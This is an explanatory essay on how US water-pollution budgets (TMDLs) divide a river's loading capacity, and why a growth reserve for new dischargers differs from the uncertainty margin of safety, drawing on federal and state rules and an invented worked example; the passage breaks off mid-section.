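# How growth reserves and uncertainty margins are confused in pollution and risk budgets

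## How a pollution limit is divided and what is held back

A pollution budget limits the total amount of a pollutant that may enter a river, a lake or the air over a region, and divides that total among the sources that release it. Regulators often leave part of the total unassigned for two reasons. New factories and suburbs will need a share, and both the limit and the figures for what each source releases are estimates that may be wrong. The part kept for new sources is a *growth reserve*, which is meant to be used later. Regulators also keep an *uncertainty margin* in case the estimates are wrong, and it gives protection only while no source uses it.

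The two amounts look alike on paper because each is load that no source holds yet, and plans and rules often merge them. The same confusion can arise in dividing any limit, such as a limit on radiation dose, on the mass of a spacecraft or, in a proposal that no regulator has adopted, on the total risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. American water pollution law is a good place to study the confusion because it requires states to write such budgets down and submit them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for approval.

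### The total maximum daily load

In the United States, the pollution budget for a water body is called a total maximum daily load, or TMDL. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* defines it as the maximum amount of a pollutant that can enter a water body if the water is to meet its quality standards and continue to meet them. A state sets those standards by naming the water's uses, such as drinking supply or swimming, and the pollution levels that would still protect those uses. People also use the term TMDL for the document that gives this maximum and its division among sources.

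The Clean Water Act, the main federal statute on water pollution, first requires dischargers to meet technology-based limits, which reflect what treatment equipment can achieve. A TMDL becomes necessary only if a river still misses its standards with those limits in place. Section 303(d) of the Act then requires the state to put the river on a list of impaired waters, rank it by priority and establish a TMDL for each pollutant responsible. EPA has 30 days to approve or disapprove each TMDL, and must write a replacement for any it disapproves.

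Congress enacted this requirement in 1972, but the states and EPA did little about it until lawsuits pushed them to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. EPA's *Withdrawal of Revisions to the Water Quality Planning and Management Regulation* (2003) counts about 800 TMDLs between 1996 and 1999 and more than 7,000 in the few years after that.

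To draw up a TMDL, a state estimates how much of the pollutant the water can take and how much is arriving from all sources. It subtracts the first figure from the second to find the reduction needed, then divides up the allowable load. The methods range from simple mass-balance arithmetic to complex computer models. Every TMDL must include a daily maximum. In *Anacostia Riverkeeper, Inc. v. McCarthy*, a federal court held that EPA had violated the Act by approving TMDLs for bacteria in Washington's waters that did not set one.

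### How a TMDL binds permits

A TMDL does not by itself order anyone to cut pollution. Most of its legal force comes through permits. A *point source*, such as a sewage works, a large feedlot or some city storm drains, needs a permit under a federal programme called the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System. The discharge limits in that permit must be "consistent with the assumptions and requirements" of the share that the TMDL gives to the source. The check usually comes at renewal. As EPA's *Revisions to the Water Quality Planning and Management Regulation* (2000) explains, the permitting authority compares an expiring permit with the TMDL and has to bring the reissued permit into line. (New dischargers into impaired waters face a further test before they can get a permit at all.)

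*Nonpoint sources* are everything else, chiefly runoff from fields and streets, and they hold no such permits. States deal with them through grants, cost-sharing, local rules and voluntary programmes, and EPA noted in 2000 that a TMDL creates no new powers over them. The nonpoint share of the budget therefore often can't be enforced the way the permitted share can. This matters for the uncertainty margin because a plan may assume cuts in farm runoff that never happen.

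### The four terms of the equation

Minnesota writes the division out most plainly. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* gives it as a sum of four parts:

TMDL = WLA + LA + MOS + RC

The total on the left must not exceed the *loading capacity*, which the federal rules define as the greatest amount of loading that a water can receive without violating its standards. This is a physical property of the river, but it can't be measured directly. For a pollutant with a numeric standard, the usual calculation multiplies the permitted concentration by the river's flow under critical conditions, such as low water in summer.

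WLA stands for *wasteload allocation*, the load that the plan assigns to point sources. LA stands for *load allocation*, which covers nonpoint sources and the natural background, such as phosphorus that would wash out of the soil even if the valley had no farms. A treatment plant can measure what leaves its pipe, but federal rules allow load allocations to range from "reasonably accurate estimates to gross allotments".

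MOS is the *margin of safety*, the legal name for the uncertainty margin in a TMDL. In Minnesota's equation, it accounts for uncertainty in the estimates of the two allocations. *Margin of safety* (2017), the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's guidance note for people who write these plans, says the margin also covers uncertainty about how the water will respond, and recommends a larger margin where data are limited. A state can also build the margin into cautious assumptions, such as a low estimate of how well a control will work. The equation may then contain no separate number for the margin.

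Minnesota has traditionally set the uncertainty margin at 10 percent of the TMDL, a figure that appeared in federal example plans. The guidance says that without further analysis "it is difficult to provide a scientific justification of this value", and suggests describing the choice as professional judgement. One better-founded method is to run the water-quality model many times with randomly varied inputs and derive the margin from the spread of the results. This still requires a policy decision beforehand about how probable it must be that the river meets its standard.

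The guidance also notes that when little is known about a river, a margin that fully accounts for the uncertainty can be so large that hardly any load remains to assign. The state would then impose its strictest controls on the waters it understands least, which the agency regards as contrary to the idea that extensive controls should rest on sound science.

The last term, RC, is *reserve capacity*, the usual name for a growth reserve in a TMDL. Minnesota describes it briefly as an allowance for future growth. *Establishing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, defines it more exactly as an allocation for load increases "from future growth and new or expanded sources". Both an existing sewage works that adds a neighbourhood and a factory that has not yet been built could therefore draw on the reserve.

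### The margin is compulsory and the reserve is not

EPA prints the same equation without the reserve, leaving three terms on the right-hand side. This follows from Section 303(d)(1)(C) of the Clean Water Act, which requires each TMDL to include a margin of safety but does not require anything to be set aside for growth. The margin has to allow for "any lack of knowledge" about how effluent limitations, the limits on what dischargers may release, relate to water quality. Harpeth Conservancy, a Tennessee river group, reproduces the provision in *Statues and Regs re TMDL* (2020).

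Read narrowly, those words cover only uncertainty about whether the river will be clean enough if dischargers keep to their limits. In 2000, EPA held that the margin must also account for errors in the estimated loads, the modelling and the monitoring. Oregon's rule lists the same three. All of these are errors about the river or what enters it. Neither list includes the arrival of a new factory, which is not an error of this kind.

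The federal rules mention future sources only in the definitions of the allocations. 40 CFR 130.2, as reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *1302 definitions*, defines a wasteload allocation as the portion of a water's loading capacity that goes to one of its "existing or future point sources of pollution". The definition of a load allocation has parallel wording for nonpoint sources. A state may therefore give a share to a plant that does not exist yet, but these definitions do not require it to do so or to list that share separately. The same section defines the TMDL as the sum of the allocations, without mentioning a growth reserve or an uncertainty margin. The margin comes from the statute and from a separate federal rule, 40 CFR 130.7, that repeats the statute's words.

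EPA tried to close this gap with a July 2000 rule that listed eleven elements every TMDL would have to contain. The eighth was the margin of safety, and the tenth was an "allowance for reasonably foreseeable increases in pollutant loads including future growth". EPA argued that the Act requires states to maintain water-quality standards as well as attain them, and that it would be hard to show a river would stay clean under a plan with no room for growth.

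Many commenters objected. Some pointed out that decisions about growth belong to local governments and saw the proposal as an attempt to control it. Others feared that the allowance would make TMDLs stricter than necessary and burden the sources already on the river. EPA kept the requirement but softened it. A state that expected no growth could say so and briefly explain why, though it might then have to revise the TMDL quickly when a new discharger arrived. A state that did expect growth could set aside one aggregate amount without naming the facilities that would get it. These changes were sensible, but they could not fully resolve the second objection, because existing sources may not discharge any amount held in reserve.

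The rule never took effect. Before it was published in the Federal Register, Congress barred EPA from spending money on it. States, industry and farm groups, and environmental organisations all challenged it in court. EPA withdrew it in March 2003, leaving the regulations of 1985 and 1992 in force. The dispute was about the whole rule, and especially its requirement for implementation plans, so the withdrawal does not show that growth reserves were rejected. Federal law still required a margin of safety, but states could still choose whether to adopt a separate growth reserve.

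### What Oregon asks for

States can add their own requirements, as Oregon has. Under its rule, a TMDL "will include" a list of elements, with separate entries for the margin of safety and reserve capacity. The plan must explain how the state derived the margin and, where feasible, quantify the uncertainties behind it. For reserve capacity, the rule reads: "The TMDL may allocate no reserve capacity and explain that decision." A TMDL can therefore set the reserve at zero, but it apparently cannot omit the subject, because reserve capacity is on the mandatory list and the only stated way to have none requires an explanation. This is close to what EPA had wanted for the whole country. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Draft Rules* (2021) proposed amendments to other parts of the programme but did not change this wording.

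The same rule defines both allocations by reference to *existing* sources only, which would leave reserve capacity to cover everything that comes later. The separation is less clear in Oregon law as a whole, because the state's general water-quality definitions, in Oregon Administrative Rules (OAR) 340-041-0002, keep the federal phrase "existing or future" for load allocations. Oregon also has a growth policy, in OAR 340-041-0004, that better waste treatment should normally absorb growth, so that existing sources do not discharge more than the state already allows them. An Oregon official could reasonably cite such a policy for setting the reserve at zero.

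The Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality's rules define a TMDL as the sum of the allocations, the background loads and "safety reserves", with no term for growth. "Reserves" here apparently means the uncertainty margin, so readers comparing state plans cannot tell from the word "reserve" alone whether an amount is held back for growth or for uncertainty.

### A river with 100 kilograms to divide

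An invented river makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that its standard for phosphorus is 0.1 milligrams per litre and that its flow in a dry summer is about 11.6 cubic metres a second. Multiplying the two and converting to a full day gives an estimated loading capacity of 100 kg a day. The state assigns 80 kg to existing sources, point and nonpoint together. It holds 10 kg as an uncertainty margin, following the customary 10 percent, and another 10 kg as a growth reserve:

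100 = 80 (existing sources) + 10 (uncertainty margin) + 10 (growth reserve)

If the existing sources discharge 120 kg a day when the state draws up the plan, they have to cut their load by a third, to 80 kg. Had the state held nothing back, they could have kept 100 kg and cut by a sixth. Each of the two held-back amounts reduces what the existing sources may discharge by the same 10 kg.

The accuracy of the 100 kg limit depends on the numbers used to calculate it. If the true low flow is nearer 10.4 cubic metres a second, the river can take only about 90 kg a day. The plan would still protect the river, provided that existing sources kept to their 80 kg and no more than 10 of the 20 kg held back had been allocated to new sources.

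## What separates a growth reserve from an uncertainty margin

In the river example, the state has assigned 80 kg a day and holds back 10 kg for growth and 10 kg for uncertainty. The two amounts differ in what the state plans to do with them, so an exact definition of either has to include that plan.

The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources defined the growth reserve in its code of the 1980s much as Oregon does now, as load "reserved for allocation to new or expanding point sources". An uncertainty margin is the gap between the best estimate of the loading capacity and the largest load that the plan will ever allow. Write C for the estimated capacity, E for the share of existing sources and G for the growth reserve. The margin M is then

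M = C − (E + G)

The state has to make M large enough to keep the chance that E + G exceeds the *true* capacity at or below a chosen level. The sum includes G even while nobody is using it, because a margin sized against today's 80 kg would be large enough only until the first new factory opened.

*Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* (Crumpacker and Butkus, 2009) departs from this usage by allowing a separately stated margin to include capacity for unknown population growth. Five questions help distinguish a growth reserve from an uncertainty margin: what the amount is for, what event justifies using it, whether protection remains after it is used, how new knowledge should change its size, and who has a claim on it.

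### What each amount is for and what justifies a draw

A growth reserve is for a decision that the state has yet to make, while an uncertainty margin is for something that the state does not know now. Future growth is also unknown, but the state can limit it by refusing a permit for a new sewage works. It cannot control whether a river turns out to carry less water than the records suggested. The distinction is weaker for nonpoint sources. A farmer who ploughs more land needs no discharge permit, so pollution from this kind of growth can reach the river without any decision by the state.

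A draw is a decision to assign part of a held-back amount. An application for a new or larger discharge justifies a draw on the growth reserve, while a draw on the uncertainty margin is justified by evidence that an estimate was wrong, such as a longer flow record that lowers the estimate of dry-summer flow.

EPA's *Considerations for Revising and Withdrawing TMDLs* (2012), a draft memorandum that does not bind the states, gives different procedures for using reserve capacity and for changing the margin of safety. A state can permit new discharges out of reserve capacity without revising the TMDL. EPA recommends only that the state give 30 days' notice and keep a record of how much reserve is left. A change to the margin of safety, or even to the assumptions behind it, counts as a revision, which generally needs EPA's approval in the same way as a new TMDL. This distinction seems right, because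 a state that uses the reserve is following a plan EPA has already approved, and using the margin would change that plan.

The margin can also work without anyone drawing on it, because load that no source uses protects the river even if no one discovers the error.

### What protection remains after a draw

Some numbers make the third test concrete. Suppose that the state's uncertainty about the river's true capacity follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on 100 kg a day with a standard deviation of 7.8 kg. Roughly two-thirds of the probability then lies between 92 and 108 kg. The 7.8 is as invented as the river, and it makes the customary 10 percent margin produce a round result. Suppose too that every source discharges exactly its share. The chance that a total load L exceeds the true capacity is

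chance = Φ((L − 100) / 7.8)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area under the curve to the left of a point.

| Total load | What the sources are using | Chance that the load exceeds true capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | Existing shares only | 0.5% |
| 90 kg | Existing shares and the growth reserve | 10% |
| 100 kg | Existing shares and both held-back amounts | 50% |

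These percentages are the probability that the plan exceeds the river's capacity, which is a single value the state does not know. They do not describe how many days a year the river will be dirty.

The middle row shows the protection that the plan offers, which is a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The state accepted that chance when it adopted the plan, so the rise from 0.5 to 10 percent as new sources arrive is not a failure. Using the margin as well raises the chance to 50 percent.

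The 0.5 percent is temporary because it holds only until the growth happens, and it does not show the public how well the state meant to protect the river. An official who quoted it as the plan's level of safety would be counting the growth reserve as protection while promising the same 10 kg to future applicants.

The chance depends on the total load, not on whether that load came from the reserve or the margin. If the state gave the margin to a factory and left the reserve untouched, the load would be 90 kg and the chance would still be 10 percent. The damage would appear only when new sources used the reserve.

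### How new knowledge changes the two amounts

The size of the uncertainty margin should depend on how much the state knows. Borsuk, Stow and Reckhow, in *Predicting the Frequency of Water Quality Standard Violations* (2002), worked this out for the Neuse River estuary in North Carolina, where nitrogen feeds algal blooms. The state standard was 40 micrograms per litre of chlorophyll a, a pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water. Under EPA guidance, a water body counted as impaired if more than 10 percent of samples exceeded the standard.

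They fitted a statistical model to about five years of fortnightly monitoring data, then ran it with 1,000 randomly drawn sets of parameters for each of several nitrogen cuts, from none to 50 percent. Each set gave a prediction of how often the estuary would break the standard. The "confidence of compliance" was the proportion of predictions below the 10 percent cutoff. Even with nitrogen halved, this confidence was only 50 percent in one section of the estuary, the bend.

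Borsuk and colleagues define the required margin of safety as the difference between the cut that gives 50 percent confidence and the larger cut that gives the confidence the managers want. In the invented river, a load of 100 kg gives 50 percent confidence and a load of 90 kg gives 90 percent, so the margin is 10 kg. On this definition, the margin can shrink only if the managers accept less confidence or someone reduces the uncertainty of the predictions.

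Suppose that better flow records halve the standard deviation to 3.9 kg. The margin for 90 percent confidence falls to 5 kg, which frees 5 kg if the central estimate stays at 100 kg. But the same records may also show that the central estimate should have been 95 kg. In that case, the largest safe load is still 90 kg, and the state has nothing extra to distribute.

The size of the margin depends heavily on how much confidence the state chooses to demand. If the state wanted 99 percent, the margin at the original level of uncertainty would be about 18 kg, leaving only 2 kg for growth. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency advises weighing the uncertainty against the value of the water and the expected cost of controls. Dilks and Freedman, in *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development* (2004), found that no policy set how much protection the margin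 should provide. They considered this one of the barriers to calculating the margin properly, so their method begins by choosing a level of protection. *Estimation of TMDLs and Margin of Safety under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2009) similarly derives the margin from the uncertainty of the analysis, the degree of protection and the vagueness of the water-quality standards, not from forecasts of growth.

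New knowledge can also reveal that a margin was too small. A phosphorus standard stands in for what people care about, such as whether they can swim in the river or fish can breed there. Reckhow, Stow and Borsuk, in *Uncertainty Between the Criterion and the Designated Use* (2002), point out that the usual margin covers uncertainty about whether a given load will meet the standard, but ignores uncertainty about whether meeting the standard will protect the use. A state that counted both kinds of uncertainty would need a larger margin to give swimmers the same confidence.

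Unlike the uncertainty margin, the growth reserve should be revised in response to information such as population forecasts and plans for new industry. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' old code required a review of each total load at least every five years and named two factors, changes in stream conditions and advances in modelling. Neither helps predict how many houses a county will build. A state may still reserve less for new dischargers when its estimate of capacity falls, but that is a choice about who should absorb the reduction.

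### Who has a claim

Future applicants have a claim on the growth reserve, but it is conditional because the state decides which of them gets a permit. EPA recommends that a new TMDL describe how the state expects to distribute the reserve.

No discharger has a claim on the margin. A Wisconsin rule in force since September 2016 defines the margin as cover for "technical uncertainties in establishing the TMDL" and treats reserve capacity separately. If a plan has no reserve, the rule does not offer a new or expanded discharge any unused margin. The discharge can add load only if the state revises the TMDL to include it or someone offsets it by reducing the same pollutant elsewhere in the watershed.

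When better data make part of the margin unnecessary, it is less clear who should get the freed load. The existing sources in the example cut their load from 120 kg to 80 kg, partly to create that margin, and could fairly ask for some of it back. A town that wants a new sewage works could also make a fair case. I don't think the freed load belongs to either by default, and the state has to decide anew who gets it.

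### A source that the plan left out

Suppose the state finds 5 kg a day coming from old septic tanks that it missed when it drew up the plan. The tanks are an *omitted source*, one that existed at the time but has no share in the budget. Their load has been entering the river all along, and the state has no application to refuse, so they are not a new source even though they are new to the budget. The margin should cover their load at first, because the state misjudged the existing loads.

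It cannot do so indefinitely. The river now receives 85 kg, and the total will reach 95 kg when the growth reserve is in use. The chance of exceeding capacity would then be about 26 percent, compared with the 10 percent the state accepted. To restore the margin, the state has to cut 5 kg from the septic tanks or other sources. It could instead shrink the growth reserve to 5 kg, but newcomers would then have less room to discharge because of a mistake they had no part in. Some rules, including Wisconsin's, count omitted sources against the growth reserve from the start. Wisconsin's rule extends reserve capacity to "other sources not allocated in the TMDL".

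If the state calculated the river's total load by adding up known sources, the total was too low because it left out the 5 kg. If the state measured phosphorus in the river, the total included the 5 kg, but probably under another heading, such as farm runoff. In that case the state has to move load from one allocation to another, and neither the growth reserve nor the uncertainty margin should change.

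Similarly, a storm drain may start to need a permit after the plan is in place. If the plan already counted the drain's load with nonpoint runoff, the river receives no extra pollution. EPA treats this as a change of category and does not ordinarily ask for a revised TMDL.

### Growth that outruns the forecast

Suppose that applicants ask for 15 kg when the reserve holds 10. The reserve should cover the first 10 kg, and the other 5 kg has to come from cuts elsewhere or a revised plan, not from the margin. Although the forecast was wrong and the margin exists to cover errors, this error is about how many people want to discharge, and the state can still refuse them.

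EPA describes a harder case in which a growing town needs a new sewage works and the TMDL reserved nothing for growth. The state may then raise the wasteload allocation and lower the load allocation, but it must revise the TMDL to do so. EPA also asks for reasonable assurance that the nonpoint cuts will happen. Without them, the new works would discharge its full share while the farms polluted as much as before, and the growth would in practice use up the margin.

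Growth that doesn't require a permit needs different treatment. If farming expands faster than expected, the extra phosphorus will be in the river before any official can refuse it. If the state set aside the growth reserve for nonpoint sources as well, the reserve should cover as much of this phosphorus as it can. Any phosphorus beyond that will, in practice, reduce the uncertainty margin until the state secures cuts. A state that expects this kind of growth should set a larger reserve at the start.

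### A river whose capacity changes with the climate

A warming climate can reduce a river's summer flow, and with it the load that the river can take. Although the future climate is uncertain, the uncertainty margin should not cover a loss of capacity that the state expects, because the margin is meant for what the state does not know. Suppose that projections show the example river's capacity falling from 100 to 95 kg, still with a standard deviation of 7.8 kg. If the state leaves the plan alone, the expected loss will use up half of the existing margin, and the chance of exceeding capacity at a load of 90 kg will rise to 26 percent.

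The state should therefore include the projected change in the loading capacity and use the margin for uncertainty about the projection. EPA's *Climate Change Considerations When Prioritizing, Developing and Implementing Total Maximum Daily Loads* (2024) allows this but does not require it. A state may set the capacity for current and reasonably projected future conditions, or set it for current conditions and account for climate change in the margin, the implementation plan or both. In the example, subtracting the 10 kg margin from a capacity of 95 kg would leave 85 kg for existing sources and growth.

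The direction of change isn't always obvious. According to EPA, the lowest seven-day flows generally rose in the Northeast and Midwest between 1940 and 2022 but fell in parts of the Southeast and West. For Lake Champlain in Vermont, EPA ran a watershed model with six climate projections and found that phosphorus loads would rise by about 30 percent on average by 2040–2070, other things being equal. But under the same projections, the lake would also be fuller and flush more quickly, which would increase its loading capacity. According to the TMDL, the 30 percent figure probably overstated the effect on the lake. Vermont responded with measures against runoff and erosion.

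Other states have used the margin to account for climate change. Vermont added 5 percent to the margin for Lake Memphremagog to cover both model uncertainty and possible climate-driven increases in flow and load. For two estuaries on Cape Cod, Massachusetts found the science insufficient to support a projection and relied on cautious assumptions throughout the model. Massachusetts was right to use the margin, because it had no projected change to include in the capacity. Vermont's choice is harder to judge because the single 5 percent figure does not show how much covers an expected increase and how much covers uncertainty.

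Climate change can also act as a source. In EPA's model of heat pollution in the Columbia and lower Snake Rivers, climate change and dams warmed the water far more than point sources did. EPA holds that a load from human-caused climate change must count as a source in the total, not as natural background. That load then needs a place among the allocations, but it doesn't belong in the growth reserve, because no future applicant will bring this heat to the river, and treating it as growth would use up room the state had promised to applicants.

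### A plant that grows within its permit

A sewage plant may have a wasteload allocation of 20 kg a day but currently discharge only 12, because the state based the allocation on the plant's flow at full capacity. As the town grows, the discharge rises to 20 kg. This increase uses neither the growth reserve nor the uncertainty margin, because it is within the plant's existing allocation.

The 8 kg of spare room is still for growth. EPA describes an allocation at design flow as one way to build reserve capacity into an individual source's share. Only this plant can use that capacity, unlike the common reserve. To expand beyond 20 kg, the plant would need a larger allocation and would have to apply for part of the common reserve like any other applicant.

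This arrangement makes two mistakes easy. A planner who forecasts the town's growth may also add it to the common reserve, reserving capacity twice for the same houses. Someone who looks only at measured discharges may see 72 kg in the river where the plan allows 80, and mistake the 8 kg difference for extra safety. That difference is temporary, like the 0.5 percent, and will disappear without any new decision by the state.

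### A surplus with no stated purpose

In EPA's version of the equation, the allocations, the margin and any reserve must add up to no more than the loading capacity, so a plan can have capacity left over that belongs to none of them. Suppose the example plan had assigned 80 kg, labelled 10 kg as a margin of safety and left the last 10 kg unlabelled. This surplus is neither a reserve nor a margin, because nobody has set it aside for future sources or claimed that the estimates are uncertain enough to require it.

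The state should leave such a surplus unused until it decides what the surplus is for. If it holds back load that it could safely have allocated, it delays some development but can correct this later, whereas if it allocates load that turns out to be necessary for protection, it has to take the load back from a business that has already built a plant. Leaving the surplus unused does not make it a permanent margin. Once the state has calculated the margin it needs, it can make the remainder a growth reserve, with public notice. The Wisconsin Legislature's published rule avoids part of the problem by requiring the state to document any amount that it leaves unallocated as a margin.

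A closed factory can leave a similar gap, and its share does not automatically become part of the margin. Under EPA's draft, a state can shift that load to another permitted point source during permitting, provided that the sum of the wasteload allocations stays the same and no stretch of the river violates its standard as a result. The state needs a revision only if it wants to add the load to the margin instead.

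### Why growth can enlarge the margin

So far the example has assumed that a new source given 10 kg will discharge exactly 10. In practice, the state knows less about a plant on a drawing board than about one with years of measurements behind it. Suppose that the new sources' load has a standard deviation of 4 kg, and that this error is independent of the error in the capacity. Independent errors combine by their squares:

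√(7.8² + 4²) ≈ 8.8 kg

The margin for 90 percent confidence is now 1.28 times 8.8, or about 11.2 kg. With the original 10 kg margin, the chance of exceeding capacity after growth is nearly 13 percent, even if the new sources discharge 10 kg on average. To keep that chance at 10 percent, the state could give out only about 9 kg of its 10 kg reserve, assuming the error shrinks in proportion to the load.

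Growth can also make the capacity harder to predict. New roads and roofs change how quickly rain reaches the river and how much water remains in a dry summer, so a model fitted to the valley before development may be less reliable afterward. Borsuk and colleagues warn that when a model fits its original data too closely, its errors under new conditions will probably be larger than its past errors. A state that approves a large suburb may therefore need to recalculate the margin, even if the suburb's pollution stays within the growth reserve.

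How growth affects the uncertainty margin depends on what the growth replaces. If a new sewage works also serves houses that used septic tanks, a metered discharge replaces a rough estimate of what the tanks released, and the margin might even shrink.

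## How plans and rules merge the two amounts

Some approved TMDLs keep the allowances for growth and uncertainty separate. The *Bayou Dorcheat TMDL for Dissolved Oxygen* (2008), in Louisiana, sets aside 10 percent of the total as a margin of safety and another 10 percent for future growth, the same shares as in the invented river example. For two nearby watersheds, the Arkansas Department of Environmental Quality's *Chloride, Copper, DO, Lead, pH, Sulfate, TDS, and Turbidity TMDLs* (2012) calculates the margin together with the total, then calculates the load for future growth.

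Ohio's plan for nutrients in the Maumee River watershed sets aside nearly fourteen times as much for uncertainty as for growth. EPA's *Attachment 1 Approval Maumee Watershed Nutrient TMDL* (2023) lists a margin of 20.6 metric tons and a growth allowance of 1.5 metric tons for each March-to-July season. Anyone who saw only the sum could hardly tell how much room new sources have.

Other rules and plans let one amount serve both purposes. They may set a single figure for both, place growth inside the margin, or use the growth reserve to cover mistakes as well. A planner may also count the same treatment-plant capacity twice.

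### One figure for two purposes

The clearest way to merge the two amounts would be to set a single percentage labelled "margin of safety and future growth". Approved TMDLs that do this are hard to find, and the plans from Louisiana, Arkansas and Ohio all treat the two separately. Some state rules come closer to combining them.

The Indiana Administrative Code's *"Total maximum daily load" or "TMDL" defined* (1997) starts with the sum of the allocations and subtracts "the sum of a specified margin of safety and any capacity reserved for growth". The definition names both purposes but combines them in one subtraction. In the river example, the state would subtract 20 kg whether it kept 10 kg for uncertainty and 10 kg for growth, or 18 kg for uncertainty and 2 kg for growth. Combining the amounts does no harm if the plan lists each one first. The word "specified" suggests that the margin needs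 its own figure, while "any" makes the growth capacity optional.

The subtraction also makes plans harder to compare across states. Minnesota adds the held-back amounts to the allocations, which gives the invented river a TMDL of 100 kg a day. Indiana's definition, read literally, subtracts them from the allocations, which gives 80 minus 20, or 60 kg, less than the existing sources may discharge. The drafters probably meant that a state should subtract the held-back amounts from the river's capacity and divide what is left. Either way, comparing the separate lines of each plan is more reliable than comparing the totals.

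Pennsylvania's rule, *25 Pa. Code § 96.4*, is vaguer. It lists "reserve factors" next to "factors of safety" among the design factors that the state will consider "as appropriate". A planner could apply one factor and defend it under either name, leaving its purpose as unclear as that of Oklahoma's "safety reserves".

A shared figure hides how much protection the state intends to keep. Suppose that the state assigns 90 kg to existing sources and labels the other 10 kg for both purposes. The label is consistent with any of these intentions, if the uncertainty about capacity is the same as before:

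| What the state intends for the 10 kg | Load after the planned growth | Chance that the load exceeds true capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All for uncertainty | 90 kg | 10% |
| Half for each | 95 kg | 26% |
| All for growth | 100 kg | 50% |

On the day the state adopts the plan, in all three versions, existing sources discharge 90 kg and the chance of exceeding capacity is 10 percent. The versions differ only in what the state will allow later, which a single label does not record.

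### Growth inside the margin

A plan can also include the reserve for growth in the margin and label the total only as a margin. Crumpacker and Butkus accept this in their conference paper *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, for which they reviewed plans from several states. They wrote that an explicit margin "can also incorporate reserve capacity for unknown population growth", and they allowed it to include effects of climate change.

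This conflicts with the paper's main recommendation. Crumpacker and Butkus wanted states to replace vague claims of caution with margins derived from quantified uncertainty, and they wanted policymakers and the public to understand the risks to the water. If the margin also includes room for new houses, the public can no longer tell from its size how uncertain the analysis is.

Their word "unknown" does point to something real, because the state cannot always refuse growth that needs no permit. Suppose that officials expect such growth to bring 5 kg a day to the invented river, with a standard deviation of 3 kg. Combined with the uncertainty about capacity, as before, this gives

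√(7.8² + 3²) ≈ 8.4 kg

and the margin for 90 percent confidence rises from 10 kg to about 10.7 kg. The uncertainty about growth therefore justifies 0.7 kg of extra margin. The expected 5 kg belongs in the growth reserve.

If the state instead put both amounts into the margin, it would report a margin of 15.7 kg and assign 84.3 kg to existing sources. At that load, the chance of exceeding capacity is about 2 percent. When the expected growth arrives, the chance rises to 10 percent, the level the state intended, but readers would find no mention of this increase in the plan.

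States also have a legal incentive to label a growth reserve as part of the margin, because the Clean Water Act requires a margin but not a reserve. EPA's checklist of minimum elements for a TMDL likewise includes the margin but not the reserve. A state that puts growth inside the margin can count load it plans to allocate to future sources toward the amount it must hold for uncertainty. An EPA reviewer who checks only that the plan has a margin would not notice.

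A presenter from the EPA's Midwest office rejected this use of the margin in slides from 2010. One slide reads "MOS is not a temporary thing", and adds that the margin "can't be used later" and does not equal future growth. The presenter also said that no percentage, including 10, was commonly accepted. Explicit margins had ranged from 5 percent to more than 40 percent of capacity.

The slides are training material and do not bind states, but their treatment of growth is consistent with the statute's purpose and the procedures in EPA's later draft memorandum. The slides' phrase "can't be used later" is a little too strong, because better data can justify a smaller margin. The point about growth still holds, because a permit application is not evidence that the river can take more pollution.

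### Wisconsin's wider growth reserve

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the growth reserve can cover some of the state's mistakes. The rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature allows reserve capacity for "new or increased discharges, or other sources not allocated in the TMDL". The last phrase is broad enough to include a source the state overlooked, such as a small factory.

The same rule requires a margin "sufficient to account for technical uncertainties in establishing the TMDL". Overlooking a factory is an error in establishing the TMDL, so an omitted source seems to fall under both the reserve and the margin provisions. The rule does not specify which amount the state should use first. Officials have a practical reason to use the reserve, because they can give the factory a share without reopening the whole plan, but this leaves less for future applicants.

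Wisconsin's older code defined reserve capacity more narrowly. The August 1985 text from the state's Department of Natural Resources limited it to "new or expanding point sources", and the formula for the total load had separate terms for this growth reserve and the uncertainty margin.

The older code normally set the nonpoint source allocation at zero, because the model behind the total already took runoff into account. But a note allowed a specific allocation for runoff in "unforeseen circumstances", so an unexpected load from farms did not have to come out of the growth reserve. However, the code set both the reserve and the margin at zero unless the rules for a particular stretch of river provided otherwise.

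The current wording matters more because some Wisconsin tables show no margin at all. In draft phosphorus tables from the Wisconsin DNR, a stretch of river labelled reach 108 has a loading capacity of 368 pounds, which the state divides as follows:

368 = 287 (nonpoint sources) + 63 (natural background) + 3 (point sources) + 15 (reserve capacity)

The Wisconsin DNR's *Allocation Tables for Total Phosphorus* (2026), a draft for the Fox Illinois River basin, likewise lists reserve capacity but no margin of safety in the key to its tables. The plans may still include a margin, because Wisconsin allows a state planner to provide it through conservative modelling assumptions, as long as the plan describes them. In that case, the reserve is the only held-back amount shown in the table.

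It is hard to tell the purpose of the reserve in reach 108 from its size. The reserve is about 5 percent of the load that remains after subtracting natural background, and the reserves in reaches 109, 110 and 111 are also within a fraction of a point of 5 percent. Growth forecasts for four separate stretches of river would be unlikely to agree so closely, so a standard percentage is the more likely explanation.

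The reserve is also nearly five times the 3 pounds that point sources in reach 108 hold now. That would be generous if it covered only new and expanding factories and sewage works in that reach. It may make more sense if the state also wants room for omitted sources, or for a large new discharger that could open in any of the reaches. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

If the state later found an omitted source of 10 pounds in reach 108 and gave it a share from the reserve, the reserve would fall to 5 pounds and the columns would still add up to 368. An official reading the new table could easily conclude that two-thirds of the expected growth had happened, even though no new discharger had arrived.

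### Treatment-plant capacity counted twice

Planners can also count the same unused capacity twice, as caution and as growth, without writing a combined figure. This can happen because of how they calculate shares for sewage works. In its 2010 slides, EPA tells states to base an individual wasteload allocation on a plant's permitted *design flow*, the volume of wastewater it may handle at full capacity. If the state knows that a plant will expand, EPA recommends using the expanded load from the start to avoid changing the plan later.

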